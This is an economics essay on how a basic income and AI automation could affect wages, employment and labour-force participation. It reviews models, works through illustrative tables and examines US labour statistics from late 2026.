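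A British simulation gives better results for jobs. Kőműves, Thoung and Zagdanski (2022), in *Macroeconomic implications of a basic income*, tested a UBI of £4,174 a year for working-age adults, with less for children and more for pensioners. It would cost £321 billion. Cuts to existing benefits would cover almost half, and higher income tax and social security contributions the rest. By 2035 in the model, GDP was 0.4% higher than without the UBI and employment was 2.3% higher. The poorest tenth of households had over 20% more income and the richest tenth had 7% less. Poorer people spend more of each extra pound, so firms sold more and hired more workers.

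Nearly all of the 2.3% rise in employment comes from sharing similar work among more workers. The researchers assumed that the scheme would cut the supply of labour by 3%, through 2% fewer hours per worker and 1% lower participation, and that firms would hire more people to replace the lost hours. If each person works 2% less, firms need about 2% more people for the same output. The fall in participation is an input to the simulation, so the result is not evidence of how many people would leave work.

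It is also hard to see where the extra workers would come from. About 4% of the British labour force was unemployed in 2022. From that level, a 1% fall in participation and a 2.3% rise in employment would leave less than 1% unemployed, unless the new jobs drew people back into the labour force. Such a shortage of workers would normally push up wages. Kőműves and colleagues assumed that it would not, because workers would choose to work less in return for a basic income. They report that allowing the usual wage response seems to raise incomes and spending further.

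They also simulated automation that eliminates 15% of British jobs by 2035. GDP fell by 5.4%, because people who had lost their wages spent less. They then added a UBI that grew to £2,231 a year per person, funded by money the central bank created. The payment replaced the lost income, so GDP recovered to 0.4% below the baseline, but employment was still 14% below it, compared with about 18% without the UBI.

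### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from who pays for the UBI, and when. Daruich and Fernández, like Jaimovich and colleagues, fund it with a tax on labour, which reduces the reward for work in every year. Daruich and Fernández also tried a consumption tax, and average welfare rose for every generation. A consumption tax also reduces what a wage can buy, but retired people and others living off their wealth pay it too, so workers bear less of the cost. Daruich and Fernández concluded that the gain came from replacing part of the labour tax, and that the UBI itself reduced the gain. They think this helps explain why Conesa and co-authors, who funded a UBI of similar size with consumption taxes, found long-run gains.

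Lower saving has opposite effects in different models. In the two American models with large losses, output depends on how much capital people have saved, so a UBI that reduces the need to save makes the country poorer. Awal modelled business ownership and found that a UBI led more people to start businesses, but that higher interest rates made owners invest less. Average welfare fell by 6.2%. In Benzell and colleagues' model, capital moves between countries, so investment in the United States does not depend only on American saving. In the British model, people who save less spend more, which raises output because firms have spare capacity.

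The British result depends mainly on the assumption of spare capacity. Kőműves and colleagues acknowledge that a model of an economy already at full capacity would probably show more inflation and smaller gains, or even losses. Their assumption would fit better than in normal times if automation put millions out of work and machines stood idle for lack of customers. It is more plausible during a slump of a few years than over the life of a permanent policy. The American models compare economies after they have fully adjusted, often decades later, so a UBI could support jobs at first and still reduce output in the long run.

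## Models in which automation lowers wages

In most of the models above, the economy loses a lot of output when people stop working, because their work is still valuable. Advanced AI could make that work much less valuable. Wages might then fall a long way, and the economy would lose less each time someone left. The number of people who leave would depend on what they could live on without a job.

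### Whether wages would fall

For most of history, people were plentiful and land was scarce, so wages stayed close to the minimum needed to survive. Since the Industrial Revolution, labour has been the scarce input, and pay in rich countries has risen greatly. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, argues that AI and robots able to do any human job would end this scarcity, because labour would be no scarcer than the machines that could replace it.

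Matthew Barnett, in an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The argument starts from a standard formula in which output depends on technology, labour, capital and land. A wage equals the extra output from one more worker, and AI that can do every job has the same effect as a huge increase in the number of workers. The table shows what happens to wages with illustrative weights of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land.

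| Change in the economy | Change in wages |
|---|---|
| 10 times the labour, same capital and land | −60% |
| 10 times the labour and capital, same land | −21% |
| 1,000 times the labour and capital, same land | −50% |
| 10 times the labour and capital, same land, technology twice as good | +59% |

The first row could describe the early years, if companies can add AI workers much faster than they can build factories and railways. The last row shows why Barnett thinks wages might still rise for many years, since AI would also speed up research. But technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy pull wages down. In the past, when wages fell below subsistence, the population shrank until they recovered. AI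 workers need only energy and hardware, so they could keep competing for jobs at wages that would not feed a person.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches the milder conclusion that wages stay positive but stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero. Suppose an AI system can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work using computing that could otherwise produce $25 worth of something else. Hiring the bookkeeper frees that computing, so her hour is worth $25. If the country then builds a hundred times as many data centres, output grows enormously but she still earns about $25.

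Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce what 1% of workers used to produce. In a competitive economy such a move can't raise total output, so these workers must already be adding at least that much. The proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land and energy are scarce too, the people in the zone would have to outbid AI companies for them, and wages could fall below their earlier level. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both. Barnett expects them to eventually limit output, and neither has evidence to settle the matter.

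Some economists answer fears like Barnett's with the principle of comparative advantage, under which people can gain from trading even with a partner who is better at everything. Barnett accepts the principle but points out that it guarantees only some gain from trade, so a person could have a job and still earn too little to buy food.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that more automation could raise average wages. The average wage is labour's share of output multiplied by output per hour. If automation cuts the share from 60% to 50% but raises output from $100 an hour to $130, the wage rises from $60 to $65. They estimate that labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries. In the United States, a 1% fall in the share would raise the average wage by about 2.4%, and the actual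 decline in the share accounts for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

These estimates come from economies in which people were still essential, so they are weak evidence about AI that can do every job. They also depend on the choice of units, because the formula uses the logarithm of dollars of capital per hour worked. Counting capital in thousands of dollars would change the answer. Autor and Kausik warn that wages could still fall in some sectors, and that a fall in labour's share caused by companies' market power would lower wages directly.

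Labour-force exit depends less on the average wage than on pay near the bottom. Over much of the same period, pay for the typical American man with only a high-school diploma fell substantially while the average wage grew. Restrepo's total could likewise include large losses for some workers. If computing is plentiful and progress depends on new software, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only people with her skills could do. Her pay changes gradually if computing is scarce, which gives her more time to move to other tasks.

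### Who should stop working

If wages fall, some people may be better off not working. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) models a person who needs a minimum amount to live on and has some income that doesn't come from work. If that income plus the most she could earn is below the minimum, she dies. If her wage is high enough, she works, at lower wages because she has to and at higher wages because she wants the money. If her other income covers the minimum, she is better off at home when her wage is below her reservation wage, which rises with that income.

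The care assistant from the earlier example fits this description. Without a transfer, she could not survive on less than $2 an hour, even if she worked all 100 of her available hours. With a transfer of $500 a week and free choice of hours, she stops working when her wage falls to $4.50 an hour.

Korinek and Juelfs then imagine a planner who sets each person's work and spending to maximize total well-being. The planner gives everyone the same amount to spend and assigns the most work to the most productive people. The table applies this rule to three people who have the care assistant's preferences and can produce $15, $20 and $30 an hour. They share what they produce and a growing income from machines.

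| Weekly machine income per person | Hours, $15 worker | Hours, $20 worker | Hours, $30 worker | Weekly spending per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 21 | 41 | 61 | $987 |
| $500 | 1 | 26 | 51 | $1,187 |
| $1,000 | 0 | 7.5 | 38 | $1,433 |
| $2,000 | 0 | 0 | 7 | $2,067 |
| $2,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $2,200 |

All three people value free time equally, but an hour off costs the group $15 if the least productive person takes it and $30 if the most productive one does, so the planner lets the least productive person stop first. Lower productivity, like a larger machine income, leads the planner to let people stop working. If better machines halved the value of everyone's work, the planner would let people stop at a lower machine income.

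The least productive person ends up better off than the others, with the same spending and more free time. Existing markets would not produce this result, because the $30 worker gets nothing extra for her 61 hours. Korinek and Juelfs note that markets would produce it if people could insure themselves and their descendants against every risk, including the effects of new technology on their incomes, but no such insurance exists. They offer the result as an ideal to compare real policies with and acknowledge that it leaves out incentives. But a UBI would produce the same order of exit without a planner. If everyone has the same payment and similar preferences, the people with the lowest wages are the first to find work not worth their time.

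Many welfare systems require people with low earning power to work or look for work in return for support, and wage subsidies such as the US Earned Income Tax Credit go only to people with earnings. Some proposals for a basic income also require public service. Korinek and Juelfs object that such rules use up the time of the people whose work produces least. If a woman can produce $5 of output an hour and values an hour at home at $8, a rule that makes her work wastes $3 an hour.

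The objection is weaker while taxes on wages pay for the benefits. A person who stops working then also stops paying those taxes, and she has no reason to consider that other workers have to make up the difference. Korinek and Juelfs do not recommend a large UBI now because they think existing programmes reach poor people more cheaply. They would start with a small payment that grows as labour's share of income falls.

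They also argue that transfers raise wages by making workers scarcer. This is plausible while workers are hard to replace, but the effect disappears in Restrepo's model, where the cost of computing fixes the bookkeeper's wage. If half of all bookkeepers stopped working, companies would use more computing, and the remaining bookkeepers would earn no more than before.

### Work for its own sake

People also get friends, routine and a sense of purpose from their jobs, and Korinek and Juelfs include these benefits in the planner's decision. The more someone enjoys her job, the lower the productivity at which she should stop working. Above a certain level of enjoyment, she should keep working even if her work is worth nothing to anyone else. Among equally productive people, those who like their jobs least should stop first.

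An unconditional payment would let people decide whether to keep doing their job based on how much they like it. A musician could go on playing for no pay, and a bored warehouse worker could quit. Korinek and Juelfs cite a Gallup report in which nearly 85% of employees worldwide, and 65% in the United States, are not engaged at work. They infer that most people could be compensated for losing their jobs with less than their wage. The survey is weak support for this, because someone can be unenthusiastic about a job and still value the colleagues or the routine.

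Korinek and Juelfs accept two possible reasons to encourage work. One person's job can benefit others, for example by keeping a workplace sociable or a country politically stable. People may also misjudge what is good for them and give up a job that was keeping them from loneliness. Either way, some people would stop working too early, and a wage subsidy could correct this. But work also harms others, for example by adding to road congestion, and some people work more than is good for them.

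A review by Jennie Brand, which Korinek and Juelfs cite, links job loss to worse health, social withdrawal, family disruption and worse school results for children. Retirement, however, makes people happier on average. Korinek and Juelfs think this is partly because society treats the two groups differently, since people regard retirement as earned and have customs and clubs to fill it. They would support jobs for people who want them during the transition, but they expect that in the long run society could provide friendship and purpose more efficiently than by making people work.

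Comparing retirees with people who lose their jobs can mislead, because people usually choose when to retire and rarely choose to lose a job. Someone who leaves work because a basic income lets her afford to has also made a choice, which suggests her experience would be closer to a retiree's. A worker whose occupation has disappeared is in a worse position, even if she receives the same payment.

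### A wage floor set by outside income

Korinek and Juelfs describe who should stop working. Eduardo Levy Yeyati's *Burning the Bridge* models a whole labour market as wages fall towards the level at which people stop working. The model describes a small country whose firms buy AI agents from abroad. Some firms export, some sell local services such as accounting, and others provide services that only people can perform, such as personal care. As agents take over tasks, workers move into the remaining jobs and wages fall.

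Every worker in the model has the same reservation wage. As long as pay is above it, everyone has as much work as they can do, and a fall in demand for labour only lowers wages. Once pay reaches the reservation wage, it cannot fall further, because nobody would accept less. Any further fall in demand reduces paid hours instead. The model does not specify whether people with unused hours are looking for work, so it does not separate unemployment from labour-force exit.

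In a simplified town, residents can together work up to 100,000 hours a week, and employers spend a fixed total on wages. The two reservation wages come from the example of the care assistant with a fixed 40-hour job, who receives a transfer of either $500 or $600 a week.

| Employers' weekly wage bill | Transfer $500, reservation wage $8.64 | Transfer $600, reservation wage $11.52 |
|---|---|---|
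| $1.5 million | 100,000 hours at $15 | 100,000 hours at $15 |
| $1 million | 100,000 hours at $10 | 86,800 hours at $11.52 |
| $800,000 | 92,600 hours at $8.64 | 69,400 hours at $11.52 |
| $600,000 | 69,400 hours at $8.64 | 52,100 hours at $11.52 |

The benchmark version of *Burning the Bridge* holds the reservation wage fixed, so the town would stay in the same column whatever the transfer. If the reservation wage rises with the transfer, as it does in Korinek and Juelfs, a larger payment moves the town to the right-hand column. The extra $100 changes nothing at a wage of $15, but when the wage bill drops to $800,000, it cuts the hours people would otherwise work by a quarter. Evidence gathered when wages are good could therefore miss most of a transfer's effect.

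People who keep their jobs earn more in the right-hand column, since employers must pay $11.52 an hour. However, the simplified town understates the job losses. In the full model, higher wages raise exporters' costs and reduce their sales, so employers would spend less on wages in total. The full model also taxes wages, and workers compare their after-tax pay with their reservation wage. With a 25% tax, a worker who wants to keep $8.64 an hour needs $11.52 before tax. In this example, funding the $500 payment with that tax reduces hours worked as much as raising the payment to $600 without a tax.

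The model's main fiscal result holds even when workers have different reservation wages. Once wages have reached the floor, replacing more local service staff with foreign agents always lowers national income, even though output per paid hour rises, because part of what customers pay goes abroad. The government then has to fund the universal grant from a smaller national income and pay more to people with unused hours. Skills also fade while agents do the work, so rehiring local workers becomes more expensive and foreign suppliers can charge more when contracts are renewed.

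### Whether a basic income slows automation

In the cases discussed so far, demand for labour falls for reasons outside workers' control. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, find that a basic income does not slow this fall, because it gives companies no reason to automate less.

In one model, several competing firms decide how many tasks to hand to AI. Suppose a task costs $100 if a person does it and $30 if AI does. A laid-off worker recovers 30% of her lost pay from a new job or benefits, so she is $70 poorer, and she would have spent half of that on the industry's products. Each layoff therefore saves a firm $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales. If seven firms share the lost sales equally, the firm that laid her off loses only $5.

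Suppose also that the cost of fitting AI into a task rises by $1 for each percentage point of tasks already automated. Each firm then automates until the cost reaches $65, at 65% of tasks. If the seven firms acted as one, they would count the whole $35 in lost sales and stop at 35%. Automating beyond 35% reduces both workers' pay and the firms' profits, but a firm that held back alone would still lose most of the sales and would forgo the savings.

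A UBI funded from general revenue adds the same amount to each firm's sales whether the firm automates or not. It raises living standards and profits, but every firm still automates 65% of its tasks. A tax of $30 on each automated task would bring the share down to 35%. Wage insurance would help by reducing the sales lost to each layoff. If laid-off workers recovered 60% of their pay instead of 30%, the industry would lose only $20 in sales per layoff, and the share of tasks that is best for the firms as a group to automate would rise to 50%.

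Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that their result does not cover every UBI design. It leaves out the effect of the tax that funds the UBI, which would matter a lot if that tax fell on automation. They also fix in advance how much pay a laid-off worker recovers. An income floor might lead her to wait longer before taking another job, or to leave the labour force. If she recovered 10% of her pay instead of 30%, each layoff would cost the industry $45 in sales, not counting what the UBI adds. Firms would still automate about 64% of their tasks, but the best share for them as a group would fall to 25%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas raise a similar worry about generous wage insurance, which could weaken the incentive to retrain.

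An income floor could also help a displaced worker recover more by giving her time to train or look for a better job. The cash trials suggest that both effects are small, but most recipients had not lost their occupations to automation, and the OpenResearch participants were looking for work when employers were hiring.

The effect on wages is probably more important. In an extension of the model, laid-off workers compete for the remaining jobs and push pay down, which makes automation less attractive. Suppose the cost of a human task falls from $100 to $80. AI now saves only $50, and firms automate 46% of tasks. If a basic income raises reservation wages and stops the fall at $90, they automate about 56%. A basic income could therefore strengthen the incentive to automate by keeping wages up, even though it has no direct effect on that incentive. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not model this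 effect. They note that a UBI would raise profits and attract new firms, so each firm would bear less of the harm it causes. With these numbers, doubling the number of firms to 14 raises the automated share only from 65% to 67.5%.

The model covers one industry for one period, and its main version assumes that owners spend none of their profits in that industry. When they spend some, the gap between 65% and 35% shrinks. The model shows how competing firms could automate too much, but it doesn't measure whether they do.

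### A fixed payment or a share of capital income

A government can fix the size of a basic income or let it grow with the economy. Growiec and colleagues argue that a fixed payment would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy. They favour a payment tied to capital income and funded by taxes on capital. Korinek and Juelfs similarly propose a payment that rises in line with all income other than wages.

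The two designs affect work at different times. The table compares a fixed UBI of $12,000 a year with one equal to 30% of capital income at three stages of an invented economy. All figures are per adult, and everyone starts with a job.

| | Before automation | Partly automated | Almost fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly wage | $40,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| Capital income | $20,000 | $60,000 | $300,000 |
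| Labour's share of income | 67% | 32% | 6% |
| Fixed UBI, compared with the wage | 30% | 43% | 60% |
| UBI tied to capital income | $6,000 | $18,000 | $90,000 |
| The same, compared with the wage | 15% | 64% | 450% |
| Output lost if one worker in ten leaves | 6.7% | 3.2% | 0.6% |

The fixed payment is larger at the start, when people's work matters most to output, but the payment tied to capital income later overtakes it. The payment tied to capital income would lead few people to stop working at first and a great many later, when the economy could do without them. The middle stage is difficult because the payment is already almost two-thirds of the wage, and the country would still lose about a tenth of its output if a third of the workers left.

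The last row assumes that each worker adds as much to output as she is paid. The long-run loss could be larger in the first two stages, because people who work less also save less, as in the models that added a UBI to today's economy. In the third stage the loss is small because, as Restrepo argues, people's work then adds to what computers produce instead of being necessary for it. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but with advanced AI "we would not be missed".

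Labour's share of income falls to zero only if AI can do every essential task. If AI can do only some of them, Growiec and colleagues expect people to move into the remaining tasks, where they would be scarce and well paid. Labour's share would settle well above zero. Wages and capital income would grow together, so a payment tied to capital income would stay at about the same percentage of the average wage, while a fixed payment would shrink towards zero relative to wages. Workers in the remaining tasks would have little reason to leave, and the economy would lose a lot if they did.

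If a tax on wages paid for the fixed UBI, the rate would have to be 30% in the first stage, 43% in the second and 60% in the third. If one worker in ten left, it would rise to 33%, 48% and 67%. As automation advances, each departure reduces output by less but raises the tax rate on the remaining workers by more. An economy could therefore reach a point where most people's work adds little to output but the government still depends on taxing their wages.

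Taxing capital avoids this, because the tax rate would not depend directly on how many people worked. The fixed UBI would take 60% of capital income in the first stage, 20% in the second and only 4% in the third, so a capital tax is hardest to rely on at the start, when exits also reduce output the most. Growiec and colleagues think that countries would need to cooperate to stop investors moving their money abroad. A tax on the use of AI models would not be a lasting substitute, because they expect AI software to earn a shrinking share of income in the long run, with most income going to the owners of scarce chips and robots.

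They also discuss "universal basic capital", which would give everyone company shares that they could not sell. The dividends would grow automatically with capital income, and they would affect a worker's decision to leave the labour force in the same way as a UBI of the same size. The main difference is political, because under a tax-funded UBI the owners of capital would have a reason to hide their profits or lobby for the payment to grow more slowly than their income.

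## What unemployment and participation figures show when workers leave

If falling wages and a generous payment led many people to stop working, the official unemployment rate might barely change. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 adults, 595 have jobs and 25 are looking for one, so that unemployment and participation rates are almost the same as in the United States in late 2026. Sixty people then stop working. The table shows how the official rates depend on what those 60 do next.

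| | Employed | Looking | Neither | Unemployment rate | Participation rate | Employment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 595 | 25 | 380 | 4.0% | 62.0% | 59.5% |
| All 60 look for work | 535 | 85 | 380 | 13.7% | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| 30 look, 30 leave the labour force | 535 | 55 | 410 | 9.3% | 59.0% | 53.5% |
| All 60 leave | 535 | 25 | 440 | 4.5% | 56.0% | 53.5% |
| All 60 leave and 5 jobseekers give up | 535 | 20 | 445 | 3.6% | 55.5% | 53.5% |

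If all 60 people who stopped working look for new jobs, unemployment comes close to the American peak of April 2020. If they all leave the labour force, the rate rises by only half a percentage point, because the same 25 jobseekers make up a larger share of a smaller labour force. If five of those jobseekers also stop looking, unemployment ends up lower than before, even though a tenth of the town's workers have stopped working. The employment rate is 53.5% in every case, so it is the best single measure of how many people have stopped working, but it doesn't show why.

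### How the rules of a payment affect the figures

A worker who loses her job can usually claim unemployment insurance only while she looks for another one. As long as she keeps applying, she counts as unemployed, even if she has little hope of getting a job. If she received the same money as a basic income, she could stop applying, and she would then no longer count as unemployed, even though she wanted a job just as much.

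A government could therefore lower the unemployment rate just by changing the type of payment. Suppose five of the town's 25 jobseekers apply for jobs only to keep their benefit. If a basic income of the same size replaces it, they stop applying, and unemployment falls from 4.0% to 3.3% without anyone finding work. In the United States, unemployment insurance excludes most people who quit and normally runs out after about six months. A basic income would have neither limit, which would make it easier to leave the labour force without first being a jobseeker.

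Recipients in the OpenResearch trial were more likely than the control group to be looking for a job. If a basic income gives people time to search for better work, some of those who stop working will keep looking and so count as unemployed rather than out of the labour force.

The rules also matter for plans that start paying a basic income when unemployment is high. Suppose the town's 60 displaced workers all look for jobs, and unemployment reaches 13.7%, which triggers a basic income. If 45 of the 85 jobseekers then stop looking, the rate falls to 7.0%. A government that ended the payment once unemployment dropped below 10% would end it even though no jobs had come back. A trigger based on the employment rate would avoid this, although it would also respond to people who had retired or gone to college.

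Unconditional payments and payments tied to work have opposite effects on participation. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, the economist Bharat Chandar expects that fewer people would work if the government gave everyone a million dollars a year, but that many would work 40 hours a week if only people who did so received the money. Participation rates could therefore differ greatly even with the same technology and the same payment.

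### Discouraged workers and broader measures

US statisticians publish six measures of unused labour, numbered U-1 to U-6. The headline unemployment rate is U-3. U-4 adds *discouraged workers*, who want a job, could start one and looked for one in the past year, but stopped because they believe there is no work for them. U-5 also includes people who meet the same conditions but stopped looking for other reasons, such as illness in the family. U-6 adds people who work part-time because they cannot get full-time hours.

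Suppose that in the town where all 60 leave, 15 still want a job and have looked for one in the past year, and five of those 15 are discouraged. As before, another 20 people work part-time and want full-time jobs.

| Measure | Before | After all 60 leave |
|---|---|---|
| U-3, the headline rate | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| U-4, adding discouraged workers | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| U-5, adding others who want a job and looked in the past year | 4.0% | 7.0% |
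| U-6, adding part-timers who want full-time work | 7.3% | 10.4% |

U-6 rises by three points, compared with half a point for the headline rate. But 45 of the 60 appear in none of these measures, and the other 15 will drop out too if they go a year without looking for work. U-6 would then return to 8.0% even though employment had not risen. The measures suit recessions, when people who give up looking often start again fairly soon, but they are much less useful when jobs disappear for good.

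Economists disagree about how often jobseekers become discouraged and stop looking for work. Michaillat and Saez (2024), in *u\* = √(uv)*, reviewed studies of the US labour market since the 1940s and found little sign that jobseekers leave the labour force in bad times. Participation hardly changes over the business cycle. That is reassuring about ordinary recessions, but when the coal industry declined, people claimed disability benefits more readily if the loss of work looked permanent. Also, in most recessions, people who stopped looking for work had no basic income to live on.

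Michaillat and Saez define full employment as the point where there are as many vacancies as jobseekers. They treat the labour force as given, because people are free to join it and the government should not overrule their choice. By this definition, a town with 25 jobseekers and 25 vacancies is at full employment both before and after the 60 people leave. The definition works well if they left because they preferred to, but it misses the problem entirely if they left because employers no longer wanted them.

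### The US figures for November 2026

At first sight, the latest American figures seem to show a mild case of unemployment falling as workers leave the labour force. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0% and participation slipped by 0.1 percentage points to 61.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). The employment rate was 59.3%, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which compiles official data. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year. Hourly pay rose by 3.0% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, so the average worker's pay bought slightly less.

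Most of the one-year fall in the labour force is a statistical artefact of new population estimates, which statisticians use to scale up the household survey's sample. In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics switched to estimates with fewer men aged 25 to 54, more women over 65 and less immigration (*Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026*, 2026). Applying them to December 2025 cuts the labour force by 1.4 million, adds 1.2 million people to the number outside it and lowers participation from 62.1% to 61.7%, but leaves the unemployment rate at 4.1%. The Bureau did not revise its official figures for 2025, so the figures for November 2025 and November 2026 use different population estimates.

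The Bureau also publishes an *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects* (2026), which spreads the correction over the earlier years. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, uses it to show that the labour force grew by 337,000 over the past year, compared with more than a million the year before.

With this correction, the fall in unemployment over the year no longer seems to be due to people giving up looking for work. According to Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, unemployment was 4.5% a year earlier, and the number of unemployed people has since fallen from 7.8 million to 6.9 million. If there are 0.9 million fewer unemployed people and 0.3 million more people in the labour force, about 1.2 million more people must have jobs.

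The Economic Policy Institute's *A weakening labor market* attributes November's drop in unemployment to workers leaving the labour force. If 178,000 jobseekers had stopped looking and nobody else had changed status, the rate would have fallen by about 0.1 percentage points, roughly the actual drop. But monthly figures from a household survey are noisy, and Berger advises against reading much into one report.

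An ageing population lowers the participation rate even if nobody of any given age behaves differently. If three in four adults under 65 participate and one in five older adults do, a one-percentage-point rise in the share of adults over 65 lowers the rate by about 0.55 points. The St. Louis Fed's *What's Behind the Sharp Drop in Labor Force Participation?* (2026) attributes most of the fall in the first half of 2026 to ageing and the statistical correction. It also found a sharp drop among people of prime working age, 25 to 54, which neither ageing nor retirement can easily explain. By November the employment rate for that age group was 80.7%, which Berger considers decent.

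Immigrants accounted for more than half of the growth in the American labour force between 2014 and 2024, according to the National Foundation for American Policy's *Labor Force Analysis* (2026). Early in 2026 the foundation estimated that there were 1.4 million fewer foreign-born workers than official projections had implied, but this number is uncertain because the survey's population estimates do not separate people born abroad from people born in the United States. Emigration lowers the participation rate less than labour-force exit does, because emigrants no longer count as part of the adult population. If the town's 60 workers had moved abroad, participation would have fallen to 59.6% instead of 56.0%.

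When fewer people join the labour force, the country needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Estimates collected by Wolfers (2026) in *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?* range from slightly below zero to 77,000 jobs a month. Job growth has averaged 47,000 a month over the last three months. Unemployment can therefore fall while hiring is weak, without large numbers of people giving up on work. Wolfers also says that the labour force has been shrinking since January 2025, but Berger's corrected figures contradict this. New population estimates are due within weeks and could change these figures again.

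Prices rose 0.7% more than hourly pay. With the wage elasticity of 0.25 used earlier, this fall in real pay would lower participation by only about 0.1 percentage points. The loss hurts workers, but it is far too small to make many of them leave work.

The monthly release does not count jobs lost to AI separately, so AI may have caused part of the prime-age drop or had almost no effect.

None of these changes comes from a basic income. The United States has no national programme, and the guaranteed income pilots have paid only tens of thousands of people in a labour force of about 171 million.

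### Whether workers exposed to AI become unemployed or leave

The best recent research measures jobs much more than it measures what happens to the people who would have held them. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) summarise the main studies in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that after generative AI spread, employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to other workers, with little effect on older workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar early-career declines in Denmark, but these were not clearly larger at firms that had adopted the technology, so something else may be responsible. Gimbel and co-authors found that the overall mix of occupations had hardly changed.

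Davis (2026) found that employment in sectors exposed to AI had grown more slowly than elsewhere since late 2022 while wages held up, and Brynjolfsson and co-authors found that wages in exposed occupations rose. They think firms are keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners. So far, AI seems to have affected some young workers by reducing the number of openings. These workers never receive a first offer, so unlike the care assistant, they don't face a choice between a worse-paid job and no job.

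A 23-year-old who cannot get a first job in software counts as unemployed if she keeps applying, as employed if she takes a job in a shop, and as out of the labour force if she starts a master's degree instead. Studies of jobs in exposed occupations show the same decline in all three cases. Distinguishing between them would take data that follow individuals, and the studies that Karger and colleagues review do not report whether the missing young workers are unemployed or out of the labour force.

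The nearest official evidence covers all displaced workers, whatever the reason they lost their jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* covers people who had held their jobs for at least three years. Just over a third had no job in January. Some will have been looking for work and others will have retired. The group also excludes the young people who appear most affected by AI.

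Berger's figures are weak evidence that displaced workers are not giving up in large numbers after a long search. Almost all of the past year's fall in unemployment was among people who had been looking for 14 weeks or less, while the number who had been looking for longer did not change. If many long-term searchers were giving up, one might expect that number to fall. But it could also stay the same if new people reached 15 weeks as fast as others gave up.

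### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues also ran the most detailed survey so far of how AI might affect participation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they questioned 69 academic economists, 52 experts from AI companies and AI policy research, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public.

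The survey described three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, the economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% probability and the rapid one 14%.

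| Participation rate | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 2025, actual | 62.6% |
| 2030, rapid scenario | 59.1% |
| 2050, rapid scenario | 55% |
| 2050, Congressional Budget Office projection | 62.2% |

The scenario figures are the economists' median forecasts. They expected AI to cause about half of the fall to 55%, and Karger and colleagues equate that half with roughly 10 million lost jobs. The economists were very unsure, giving an 80% chance that the 2050 figure would be between 45.5% and 61%.

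In the rapid scenario, the economists forecast an unemployment rate of only 6%. If the participation rate were 55% at the same time, 51.7% of adults would have jobs, compared with 59.3% in November 2026. The share of adults looking for work would rise by less than one percentage point, and the share outside the labour force by almost seven. The economists therefore expect an outcome much closer to the row of the town's table in which people leave the labour force than to the row in which they look for work.

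The exercise has a large gap because its scenarios describe what AI can do but not what benefits or dividends people without jobs would receive. Karger and colleagues did tell respondents to bear in mind that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties could delay the use of AI. One economist might have forecast 50% because she expected generous payments to everyone, and another might have given the same number because she expected mass discouragement. A third might have forecast 60% because she thought there would be no payments and people would have to take whatever work they could find. The median of 55% can therefore combine forecasts based on very different assumptions about income.

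Karger and colleagues found that experts differed more over the economic effects of very capable AI than over how fast it would improve. Different assumptions about transfers could account for some of this disagreement, because they could lead two people with the same view of AI to expect different participation rates. The survey cannot show how much these assumptions contributed.

Respondents estimated the effect of a basic income separately, as one of six policies. The economists expected it to lower participation by 2 points, or about 5.5 million people. That 2-point drop is about half the fall in employment in the OpenResearch trial. Subtracting it from the 55% could count some exits twice, because some respondents may already have assumed a basic income. The policy had the support of 37% of the economists and 48% of the public, while 38% of the economists opposed it. The economists'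 preferred policy was retraining, which 72% supported. They expected it to raise participation by one point in the rapid scenario.

The "10 million lost jobs" figure comes from a fall in participation, so it includes anyone whom AI would make rich enough to stop working. Chandar was one of five economists on a *Wall Street Journal* panel of 16 who predicted that AI would lead to net job losses, and expects this mainly because people will be able to live well without a job. Chandar thinks they will live on capital income, which has only an income effect. If people had to work to eat, Chandar argues, most of the adjustment would be in wages and hours, and participation would stay about the same.

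### Whether lower participation is a loss

Quitting a job and losing one affect a worker very differently. The care assistant with a $500 weekly transfer and a 40-hour job has a reservation wage of $8.64 an hour, which is the value she places on each hour away from the job. If her pay falls to $8 an hour and she quits, she is 64 cents an hour better off than if she had stayed. If her employer lays her off from a job paying $15 an hour and she cannot find another, she is $6.36 an hour worse off.

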